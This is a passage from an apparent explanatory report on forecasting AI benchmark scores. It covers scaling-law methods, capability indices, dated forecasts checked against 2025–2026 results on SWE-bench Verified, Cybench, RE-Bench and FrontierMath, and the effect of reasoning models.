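The same method also worked in a small test on benchmarks of AI agents. The researchers left out the top 10% of models and used the rest, which all scored more than 10 points lower, to correctly predict the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard. HumanEval had a large weight in the predictions for both benchmarks, so programming ability seems to matter for agent tasks. But three correct predictions about two models are too few to establish how often the method would fail.

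"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" also tested whether results from weak models can predict how much a prompting technique will help strong ones. It fitted separate curves to GSM8K scores for plain prompts and for chain-of-thought prompts, which get a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Both curves predicted the larger models' scores well, and chain-of-thought prompts helped more capable models more. Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on text written by other models, began to benefit earlier than other families but then gained more slowly.

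The method's main drawback for forecasters is that it predicts a model's score on one task from the same model's scores on other tasks. Ruan and colleagues revised the paper in July 2024 to make this clearer. Someone who already knew GPT-4's results on MMLU and HumanEval could predict its result on AgentBench. A forecast for 2030 involves a model that doesn't exist yet, so forecasters have to estimate its abilities from a trend in compute or time. The method makes it easier to convert general ability into a score on a particular task, but forecasters still have to predict the growth of general ability separately.

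### Different skills and different uses of compute

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), Cai, Cui and colleagues use a larger dataset of 285 models from 170 families, scored on 12 benchmarks. They argue that Ruan and colleagues estimate too many separate constants for each family, which leads to poor fits and weak predictions. They instead give each family its own starting level in each skill but assume that extra parameters and training text bring the same gains in every family.

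The study measures four skills with one benchmark each: mathematics (MATH), following instructions (IFEval), common sense (HellaSwag) and logical reasoning (BBH). For mathematics, a proportional increase in training text has an estimated 1.8 times the effect of the same increase in parameters. For common sense, parameters have an estimated 2.2 times the effect of text. Two models trained with equal compute can therefore have different strengths if their developers divided it differently between parameters and training text, and a forecast based only on total compute misses this difference.

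Cai and colleagues also use the fitted model to work out the best way to allocate a given amount of compute. For a mathematics model with 4 × 10^21 FLOP, their formula recommends 70 million parameters and 9.5 trillion tokens of text. The researchers restricted both numbers to the range of their data, but hardly any developer would train so small a model on so much text. Because the data are observational, they can show how scores vary among the combinations that developers choose but give very little information about very different combinations.

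Unlike most earlier work, the framework gives a range for each prediction. The researchers withheld larger models, such as Qwen-2-72B and Llama-3-70B, but kept smaller models from the same families in the fit. Nearly all the true scores fell inside the 95% ranges. Most of these ranges were narrow, but those for GPQA and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, were wide. More data would narrow them only slightly, because most of the width comes from variation between models that the fitted skills don't explain. This is consistent with the weak relation between compute and GPQA scores.

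### Whether the relations last

Withholding the larger models in a known family tests predictions across size, but not whether a relation found one year will hold the next. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examine change over time directly. They collected results for about 7,000 versions of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, released between 2022 and 2026. Most had received instruction tuning or other training after pretraining.

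For each level of compute, they estimate the score that 98% of models fall below, rather than the average score. This boundary comes close to the best that developers can achieve with a given amount of pretraining, without depending on a single lucky or suspicious result. At 10^24 FLOP, it is 42% on GPQA, 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 83% on IFEval.

The boundary rises more regularly with compute than the scores of individual base models do, and larger base models quite often score below smaller ones. Base models are close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge. They are far below it on mathematics and instruction following, so how close a developer gets to the score its compute makes possible on these tasks depends on later training.

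To test whether the boundary was stable over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods, the last three of which were the quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many new models exceeded it on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. The MATH boundary kept rising, so a curve fitted to old models would have underestimated what the same compute could achieve later.

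A margin of 2 points is a looser test than it seems. If 96% of new models are below the boundary, 4% are above it instead of the intended 2%. The error in the other direction can't exceed 2 points, because the share below the boundary can't exceed 100%. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-shaped boundary was off by 2.2 points, but a flat line that ignored compute was off by only 3.6.

The periods are also too short to rule out steady improvement in algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, it falls by a factor of about 1.6 in a quarter. At 14 points per tenfold increase in compute, that would raise GPQA scores by less than 3 points. Over several years, the same improvement would move the boundary a long way. The researchers also compared periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, to avoid extrapolating.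 Their results support applying last quarter's relation to next quarter's models of similar size, a much smaller extrapolation than applying it to models with 1,000 times the compute.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

A long trend needs a measure that doesn't run out when a benchmark saturates. Epoch AI's solution resembles chess ratings, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, because chess puzzles can have ratings just as players do. Each model gets a number for its capability, and each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty on the same scale. The equation is

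score = σ(α·(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-curve that turns log-odds back into a score between 0 and 1. (C stands for compute in the earlier formulas.) When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The slope α is small if a benchmark contains a wide range of easy and hard questions, and large if they are all about equally hard.

The table applies this to two imaginary benchmarks with the same difficulty, 2.09, using published capability estimates for three OpenAI models.

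| Model | Capability | Score with a slope of 3 | Score with a slope of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 19% | 1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 84% | 99.6% |

The second benchmark goes from almost useless to saturated within this range. Someone who looked only at its scores might conclude that capability had jumped suddenly, although it rose by similar amounts at each step.

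The equation can also be used to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If one model was tested on an easy benchmark and another on a hard one, the scores of models tested on both show how much harder the second benchmark is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. It uses the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, the paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

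The estimates are least reliable for new, very hard benchmarks. Most models score close to zero on them, where the S-curve is nearly flat, and the researchers think the fit probably makes these benchmarks look harder than they are. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight without adding any information.

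The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating, and rescales the results to make them easier to read. It now uses 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models, leaving out models with fewer than four scores or released before 2023. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example at different levels of thinking effort, only the highest counts. The index therefore rises when models make better use of inference compute, as well as when developers spend more on training.

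### How far one number can go

A single capability number is useful only if different benchmarks rank models in largely the same order. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models they have in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time.

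Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. The effect can be large. If each score is the sum of general ability and an independent quirk of that model on that benchmark, and ability has three times the variance of the quirks, two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.75. Among models released within a few months of each other, ability might have only half the variance of the quirks, and the correlation would fall to 0.33. Epoch AI gives a similar warning and adds that some pairs of benchmarks have only a few models in common. A high correlation over many years therefore supports using one number to track long-run progress, but not to choose between this month's leading models.

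The differences between developers are partly systematic. Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and several do worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a separate analysis by Burnham, which found that the second most important difference between models was "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A forecast for one benchmark can therefore be wrong because a different developer takes the lead, even if general capability grows as expected.

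Correlations between benchmarks also can't show why scores rise together. The scores may depend on a common underlying ability, or developers may prepare their models for many popular tests at once, which would raise all the scores without raising ability by as much.

### The trend and its acceleration

On the original scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend was close to a straight line, even though the method uses no information about release dates or compute. This regularity is some of the best evidence that overall progress can be extrapolated, and it is consistent with the finding from the controlled experiments that averages are easier to predict than single tasks.

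Dividing the trend between compute and algorithms is much harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the formula

C = k·ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain from more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The researchers estimated k within three Llama families, where the recipe stays about the same, and then calculated how fast b must have risen to explain the progress at the frontier. The next table adds the contribution of compute, assuming that it grows fivefold a year.

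| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Share from compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 49% |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 33% |

All three rows add up to nearly the same total, slightly above the observed 0.55, but they divide it differently among its sources. Uncertainty about this split is why *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a range of 1 to 50 around its central estimate of a sixfold yearly fall in compute requirements. Each family also has only four models, all from before reasoning training became common. Uncertainty about the split doesn't matter for extending the total trend, but it is the main problem in predicting what a slowdown in compute would do.

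The trend may also have become steeper. When the researchers allowed the growth rate to change once, the best fit placed the change in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio is 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 they had chosen for detecting an acceleration. On the rescaled index, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a growth rate of about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

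The same kind of test often finds accelerations that aren't there. In simulated data with steady progress, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the amount of noise and the length of the record. Even if the test never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would raise a forecaster's confidence from 50% to only about 72%. The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete also began to grow faster in 2024, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to four, which strengthens the case for a real acceleration. But the two measures cover many of the same models, so they are not fully independent.

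If the acceleration is real, its cause is uncertain. Reasoning models, the explanation mentioned earlier, appeared five months after the estimated change, though that date may be imprecise because only a few models set new records each year. A forecaster also has to decide which slope to extend. Over five years, 0.352 units a year gives a rise of 1.8 and 0.689 gives 3.4, so this choice matters more than the quoted uncertainty in either trend.

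### Whether one gain predicts the next

The strongest challenge to forecasts for individual tasks came from a forum post in 2022. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* found that a BIG-Bench or MMLU task's improvement between a small and a medium model did not predict its improvement between the medium and a large one. The correlation was about zero for Google DeepMind's Gopher models and for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla. For Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, R² was 0.04. Using log-odds for Gopher made no difference.

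Noise is part of the explanation, because both gains depend on the medium model's score. The first gain is y₂ − y₁ and the second is y₃ − y₂, where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the scores of the small, medium and large models. When chance raises y₂ on a task, the first gain is too large and the second too small.

Suppose the true gain is the same on every task, so that measured gains differ only because of independent errors in the scores, each with variance σ². Each gain contains two errors, so its variance is 2σ². The two gains share only the error in y₂, which enters them with opposite signs, so their covariance is −σ². Noise alone therefore produces a correlation of −σ²/(2σ²), or −0.5.

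The post's author knew that noise pushes the correlation down, and argued that real differences between tasks were unlikely to cancel it exactly every time. How much they cancel depends on the size of those differences. If the true gains have variance τ² at both steps and a true correlation of ρ, the observed correlation is

(ρτ² − σ²)/(τ² + 2σ²)

Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, which gives a mid-range score a standard error of about 5 points. With that amount of noise, the formula gives:

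| Spread of true gains (standard deviation) | True correlation of 0 | True correlation of 0.5 | True correlation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 10 points | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 20 points | −0.06 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

An observed correlation of zero is thus consistent with a perfect relation, if true gains vary no more than the noise, or with almost no relation, if they vary much more. The cancellation doesn't need to be exact. With 60 tasks, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.13, so true values of −0.17 or 0.17 would often be hard to tell from zero. These figures assume that the three models' errors are independent, but the models answer the same questions, so the real noise is probably somewhat smaller.

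A correlation near zero is even more likely when some models score at chance. On MMLU, the smaller models were mostly guessing, so their first "gain" was noise, while the largest model made real gains that differed widely between subjects. If the noise is again 5 points and the real gains have a spread of 20, the expected correlation is −0.17, which is close to zero without any coincidence. According to a later edit to the post, a reader found a negative correlation among the smallest Gopher models, where one would expect noise to dominate.

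Noise probably explains much of the MMLU result, but it is a less convincing explanation for PaLM, whose medium model had more real ability to measure. An R² of 0.04 means a correlation of either 0.2 or −0.2. If it was positive, as one commenter thought, the true correlation would be about 0.55 with a 10-point spread in true gains and 0.29 with a 20-point spread. The post's author published the raw scores, so anyone could use them to estimate the spread and narrow this down.

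S-curves are another reason for a weak correlation in raw scores. A task that goes from 3% to 9% to 25% gains 6 points and then 16, while one that goes from 62% to 85% to 95% gains 23 and then 10. Both improve at about the same steady rate in log-odds, but the task with the larger first gain has the smaller second gain. S-curves can't be the full explanation, because using log-odds didn't help with Gopher, though log-odds don't remove noise or the problem of scores at chance.

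Much of Epoch AI's premise could still hold even if the true correlation were zero. The post tested whether tasks that improve unusually fast continue to do so. If every task gained a random 5 to 25 points at each step, the correlation would be zero, yet every task would keep improving and a forecast of 15 more points would never be off by more than 10. But a task's earlier gain would not help predict how fast that particular task would improve next. A curve fitted to many models over several orders of magnitude of compute, like those of Ruan and colleagues, depends far less on any one noisy score.

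### The missing compute figures

Developers of open-weight models usually publish the number of parameters and training tokens, so researchers can estimate training compute as roughly six times the product of the two. For closed models, researchers often have neither figure. Ruan and colleagues already lacked compute figures for GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they predicted agent performance from other benchmark scores. No public compute estimates appear to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026.

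Without compute figures, outsiders can measure how much capability has risen but not how much compute it took. On the average k from the three Llama families, 0.168, a rise of 0.689 units would require about 60 times as much compute if algorithms did not improve. A developer could have reached the same benchmark scores with five times as much compute or with thirty times as much. In the first case, most of the rise came from better methods, and the trend could survive a slowdown in compute fairly well. In the second, the trend would be far more vulnerable to a slowdown.

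## Forecasts that can now be checked

Anyone can grade a dated forecast without knowing how much compute the developer used. Several forecasters made predictions between 2020 and 2025 that can now be checked against later models. Some predicted scores from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which tests Epoch AI's premise fairly directly. Most predicted scores from the date alone, so their successes are harder to interpret.

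### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In an early example cited by Pimpale and colleagues, Lukas Finnveden used GPT-3's results in December 2020 to extrapolate future models' scores on benchmarks such as SuperGLUE and ANLI. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in eight sizes and tested them all on the same tasks, so his data resembled a controlled experiment. He normalised the scores, using his guess at the best achievable result as the ceiling, plotted them against loss, and extended the trend. His forecasts gave the score a model should get at a given loss, regardless of when it was trained.

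Google's PaLM provided the first check on his forecast in 2022. It had three times as many parameters as the largest GPT-3 model, and its scores roughly continued the trend. This was an easy test, because Google had scaled up PaLM in much the same way as OpenAI had scaled up GPT-3.

In 2023, Finnveden added PaLM-2 and GPT-4 and changed the horizontal axis. The old axis showed loss on GPT-3's own validation text, and he had used the 2020 scaling laws to estimate how much compute each loss would take. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla had since shown that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. The new axis showed reducible loss, the part of the loss that more scaling can remove, according to DeepMind's formula:

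reducible loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, the first term is 0.04 and the second 0.19, so most of the remaining loss comes from too little training text. A developer who divided compute optimally between parameters and tokens could match the total of PaLM's two terms with a little over a quarter of its compute. The new axis therefore predicts faster progress even without data from new models.

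PaLM-2 was roughly on trend, though its position is uncertain because Finnveden relied on a leaked report of its size and training text. He estimated its equivalent compute at between 3.9 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the average forecasts for those two figures, one was slightly below PaLM-2's actual results and the other slightly above. Because the range spans a factor of 3.6, the trend was not hard to match.

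GPT-4 was a clearer test, but a limited one, because OpenAI had published its scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the series. Finnveden estimated its training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 8 times PaLM's and over 60 times that of the largest GPT-3 model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4 compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science | Better, so the forecast was too slow |
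| HellaSwag | Everyday events | As predicted |
| WinoGrande | Common sense | Worse, so the forecast was too fast |
| DROP | Reading and arithmetic | Worse, so the forecast was too fast |

On average, GPT-4 was right on trend. Finnveden thought this might count as slightly below trend, because he had expected better from a model that OpenAI had finetuned and presumably built with improved algorithms. With only four benchmarks, which were already close to saturation, a difference of a few points could be noise. The result matches Gadre and colleagues' controlled experiments, where the average was much easier to predict than any single task.

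### From dates to agents' scores

Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts about AI agents, which use software tools to work through tasks in many steps, in February 2025. The researchers didn't have compute figures for most frontier models, so they needed a way to predict benchmark scores from release dates.

Their route goes through Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points higher than another wins about 64% of comparisons. The forecast then takes two steps:

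z = c·t + d

y = σ(e·z + f)

Here t is the release date, z is the rating, y is the benchmark score, σ is the S-curve, and the other letters are constants. The researchers fitted the first equation only to models that had the highest rating when they came out. They fitted the second to all their models, assuming that a given rating means the same for a frontier model as for any other.

Substituting the first line into the second gives y = σ(e·c·t + e·d + f), which is another S-curve in time. The forecast therefore has the same shape as Epoch AI's, and using ratings as an intermediate step only changes which data determine the slope. That can still help a lot, because many more models had ratings than the 17 the researchers had for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench (a set of cybersecurity competition tasks) or the eight they had for RE-Bench.

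Pimpale and colleagues chose this route by backtesting six methods, including the two direct ones described earlier. They split the models into four groups by release date. To predict each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points. PC-1 is the main ability that Ruan and colleagues' method extracts from a set of benchmark scores.

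| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

PC-1 did best in the backtest, but calculating it requires scores on a set of benchmarks, and many frontier models lacked those scores. The researchers therefore used the second-best method. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest gives little evidence about a forecast ten months ahead.

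One forecast was for agents with a basic setup, which consisted of a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, with at most 50 messages per task. The other was for the best published results, which often came from agents with prompts and tools designed for the benchmark. The gap was large from the start, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the basic setup and 62.2% with the best public one.

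"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that in January 2026 plain agents would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would score 87%. On Cybench, it predicted 55% and 66%. It made only one forecast for RE-Bench, a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of human experts.

### The scores at the end of 2025

In a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, 421 people predicted some of the same results. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025. The survey opened around the time OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, so the table gives starting scores before and after o3 where they differ. OSWorld tests whether agents can carry out simple tasks on a computer.

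| Benchmark | Starting score | Pimpale and colleagues, best agents | Survey median | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60, then 0.61 | 0.73 (little tuning) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

Pimpale and colleagues overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by 6 points and underestimated the Cybench score by 16. They also expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 and on Cybench around December 2026. Relative to their forecast curves, the actual SWE-bench Verified score arrived about three months late and the Cybench score about six months early.

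The error on RE-Bench was larger. The forecast was for a score of 1 around December 2026 and, on the same curve, 1.13 around May 2027, about 17 months after that score was actually reached. The result was still well within the 95% range for reaching 1, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A range that wide fairly reflects the uncertainty but is of little use for planning.

Two differences make the RE-Bench comparison less exact. The forecast was based on agents that the testers had made little effort to tune, and the 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covers only five of the seven tasks. The estimated maximum score ranges from 1.25 to 2.53 across tasks. The average maximum for the five included tasks could be from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing, so 1.13 on five tasks may not be equivalent to 1.13 on all seven.

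The 54% forecast for plain agents can't be graded against these figures, because it applies to one simple setup without extra inference compute, while 80.9% is the best result anyone reported.

Forecasts should also beat the assumption that nothing will change. On Cybench, that assumption would have been wrong by 47 points, so even a poor forecast was much better. Forecasting added least on SWE-bench Verified, the most popular benchmark in the table. Repeating o3's 71.7% there would have missed by 9 points, compared with 6 for Pimpale and colleagues and 7 for the survey.

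Cybench scores may have risen faster because developers had more room to improve their agents. Pimpale and colleagues' two forecasts for Cybench were only 11 points apart, compared with 33 for SWE-bench Verified, and they thought this was because few people had yet tried to build good agents for Cybench. A curve fitted to the scores of poorly equipped agents will be too low once developers equip them properly.

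### The forecasts in *AI in 2030*

Epoch AI made its forecasts in September 2025, so there has been less time to test them. It expected SWE-bench to be solved in 2026, RE-Bench in 2027, FrontierMath as early as 2027, and open-ended questions about biology protocols by 2030. The report didn't define "solved" as a particular score.

For SWE-bench Verified, the 80.9% score at the end of 2025 shows only whether progress was on course, and the answer depends on the starting point. Measured from the 55% that preceded o3, log-odds rose by 1.24 over the year, a pace that would bring the score to 90% in about August 2026. If the starting point is o3's 71.7%, the rise was only 0.51, and the score would not reach 90% until the middle of 2027. OpenAI announced o3 months before releasing it, the kind of awkward case that Epoch AI mentions in its appendix. Anyone grading the final result will also have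 to allow for the faulty tests that auditors have found in the benchmark.

Progress on RE-Bench looks well in line with the forecast, provided that the two missing tasks don't change the result. During 2025, the best score rose from 41% to 75% of the maximum, which Epoch AI assumes is 1.5. If its log-odds kept rising at that pace, the score would reach 90% of the maximum in about September 2026 and 95% in early 2027.

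The FrontierMath forecast is the easiest to grade wrongly. The benchmark's problems come in four tiers of difficulty, with Tier 4 the hardest, but Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), which reproduces the report's projection, uses "FrontierMath" to mean only the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. As of October 2025, the best single run had solved 29% of them. The projected score reaches 70% in the first half of 2026.

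The best-known later result is from FrontierMath Tier 4. When the tier came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) introduced a corrected set of 43 problems, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). GPT-6 Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

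The forecast of "as early as 2027" was probably too late. Tier 4 is meant to be harder than the problems whose scores Epoch AI extrapolated, so a model that solves nearly all of it should do very well on a sound version of the easier tiers. This evidence is strong but indirect, because the Tier 4 result comes from different problems and can't be plotted as the next point on the report's curve.

Errors in the original Tiers 1–3 also complicate the 70% projection, because they limited the raw score to about 57%. Corrected for that ceiling, the 40.7% from the end of 2025 becomes 71%. By this measure, models reached the level projected for the first half of 2026 slightly early, although their raw score was still below 70%.

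The biology forecast is for 2030, which is still several years away. The report attached large uncertainty to it, and an early score would be weak evidence of whether models will answer such questions reliably by then.

### What repeated attempts could predict

Before anyone knew these results, Epoch AI tried another way to forecast progress on FrontierMath. If a model solves a problem once in many attempts, a later model may well solve it every time. The benchmark's answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are rare.

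Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times and counted the problems it had solved at least once:

| Attempts | Problems solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of the number of runs helped less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never solve more than 50% of the problems, however many times it was run. Epoch AI then added all its other runs, from several developers' models, which raised the share of problems solved at least once to 57%. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, probably because it could search the web. Epoch AI guessed that all these models together would solve less than 70% of the problems, even with unlimited runs.

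The 57% made the projected rise seem plausible, since a later model could get most of the way to 70% just by becoming more reliable. It also happens to equal the ceiling implied by the errors that Epoch AI found later. Models may have received credit on some faulty problems, so the two figures may not cover the same problems. But the models may together have already solved most of the sound problems, and errors in the answer key may partly explain what looked like the limit of their ability.

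A small experiment by Epoch AI is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it. GPT-5 was given another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it failed every time. Wrong answer keys would produce that result, but so would problems that are very hard. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, the model will succeed once in 1,024 attempts on average, and it will need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem at least once.

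### People compared with curves

The survey respondents did at least as well as the curves. On the three benchmarks that both covered, the respondents' median forecast was slightly less accurate on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench and far more accurate on RE-Bench. They also came within a point of the FrontierMath result.

The forecasters were an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those people forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest but were about as accurate. This makes some sense, because a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that the scores mean much.

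Some respondents argued that developers work hard to raise their SWE-bench Verified scores and that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. On Cybench, several expected developers to avoid reporting high scores, which might attract scrutiny, and others thought the tasks were hard. Pimpale and colleagues' curve didn't account for developers' motives, but it was also too fast on SWE-bench Verified and too slow on Cybench. Both sets of forecasts may have had the same flaw, or progress on both benchmarks may just have been unusual that year.

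*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert in another panel forecast a 2026 score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. GPT-5.2, which already existed at the end of 2025, scored 33% on one problem set. The exact error is uncertain because other sets may be harder or easier, but the institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

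The contrast between the two panels is a reason to be careful with the phrase "expert forecast". The survey's respondents already followed AI progress closely, and they saw recent scores for the well-known benchmarks they were asked about. They still did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

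### How reasoning models changed the trends

Reasoning models spend more compute on each answer, which none of the simpler curves include. One way to add it is to extend the earlier formula:

logit(p) = a + b·log₁₀(A·C) + g·log₁₀(I)

C is training compute, A is the quality of algorithms, I is the compute spent on each answer, and g is the gain from a tenfold increase in I. As long as I stays constant, so does the last term, and forecasters can ignore it. A one-time increase in I makes the curve jump without changing its slope, while a continuing increase makes the curve steeper. Reasoning training can also increase g by teaching models to make better use of the extra compute.

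The 2025 results contain examples of both patterns. The next table splits each benchmark's gain in log-odds into the part that came with the announcement of o3 and the part that came during the rest of the year. The RE-Bench figures use Epoch AI's maximum score of 1.5.

| Benchmark | Gain when OpenAI announced o3 | Gain over the rest of the year |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.73 | 0.51 |
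| RE-Bench | 0.03 | 1.49 |

Reported scores on FrontierMath rose more than three times as much with a single announcement as they did over the following year. A forecast that extended the earlier trend from 2% would have been far too low, and one that assumed the jump was the new pace would have greatly overestimated later progress. Scores on RE-Bench hardly changed at first and then rose quickly. Even a forecaster who knew that reasoning models were coming would have had trouble predicting which benchmark scores they would raise, and when.

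Extra attempts alone probably can't explain a jump like the one on FrontierMath. GPT-5's score rose from 29% to 46% over 32 attempts, a gain of only 0.73 in log-odds, even though a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. The comparison is loose, since GPT-5 is already a reasoning model and had less left to gain. But it suggests that the training mattered more than the additional compute per answer.

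Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might underestimate the pace of progress, because their compute figures covered only pretraining and nearly all their data came from models without reasoning training. Progress was faster than they forecast on Cybench and RE-Bench, but slower on SWE-bench Verified. Raising all three forecasts to allow for reasoning models would therefore have made the SWE-bench Verified forecast worse.

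### Whether the forecasts were right for the right reason

Epoch AI argues that scores rise predictably because compute does. It notes that the trend in training compute up to 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. The link from compute to scores is harder to test, and most of the forecasts above are weak tests of it.

Finnveden's series comes closest, because he predicted scores from estimates of parameters, training text and compute. But if algorithms were improving as fast as later estimates suggest, GPT-4 should have scored above the trend line. At 3.5-fold a year, one year of better algorithms after PaLM would be equivalent to about half an order of magnitude more compute. On benchmarks close to their ceiling, that might add only a few points, too small a difference to detect from four scattered results. The series is good evidence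 that scaling continued to work, but not that compute caused most of the improvement.

The curves fitted to dates would have given the same forecasts whatever had caused the trend, so their accuracy supports only the claim that progress will continue at a similar pace. In Pimpale and colleagues' backtest, forecasts that started from dates and used an intermediate measure were more accurate than those that started from compute. This doesn't refute Epoch AI, since a date also reflects growth in compute.

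Developers' choices are another possible explanation. According to Epoch AI, many developers optimise their models for SWE-bench Verified, and some people's job is to raise the score. A trend can then continue because companies put in whatever effort it takes. A forecast based on that trend may be right about the benchmark but too optimistic about software engineering in general. The effect of developers' effort is also hard to predict, since scores on Cybench, where developers had apparently made less effort at first, exceeded the forecast by a wide margin.

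FrontierMath is the hardest case to explain by training compute alone. At the slope in the earlier worked example, the jump that came with o3 would have required about 600 times as much training compute. The true slope for FrontierMath could be steeper, but training compute grew by far less than that between one generation of models and the next. Epoch AI replies that reasoning training worked only once models were large enough, but that wouldn't have helped anyone predict the 24%.

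The survey respondents predicted FrontierMath almost perfectly, but many of them had already seen o3's score. Starting from 24%, they had to predict an ordinary year's progress on a task where improvement was well under way, which is the situation Epoch AI's premise describes. A sustained slowdown in compute would be a much better test of Epoch AI's explanation for the dated forecasts. If scores kept rising at the old pace, that explanation would be wrong even though the forecasts were right.

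## Audits of the benchmarks: errors, leaked answers and ceilings

Checking forecasts against benchmark results assumes that the results are right. In 2026, OpenAI and Epoch AI audited three leading benchmarks for coding and mathematics and found serious errors in all of them. Faulty tasks usually lower scores, because a model gets no credit for a correct answer. Leaked answers and practice on similar tasks raise scores. This second effect may grow over time, because newer models may have had more of both, while the faulty tasks stay the same for every model.

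### Correct fixes that fail the tests

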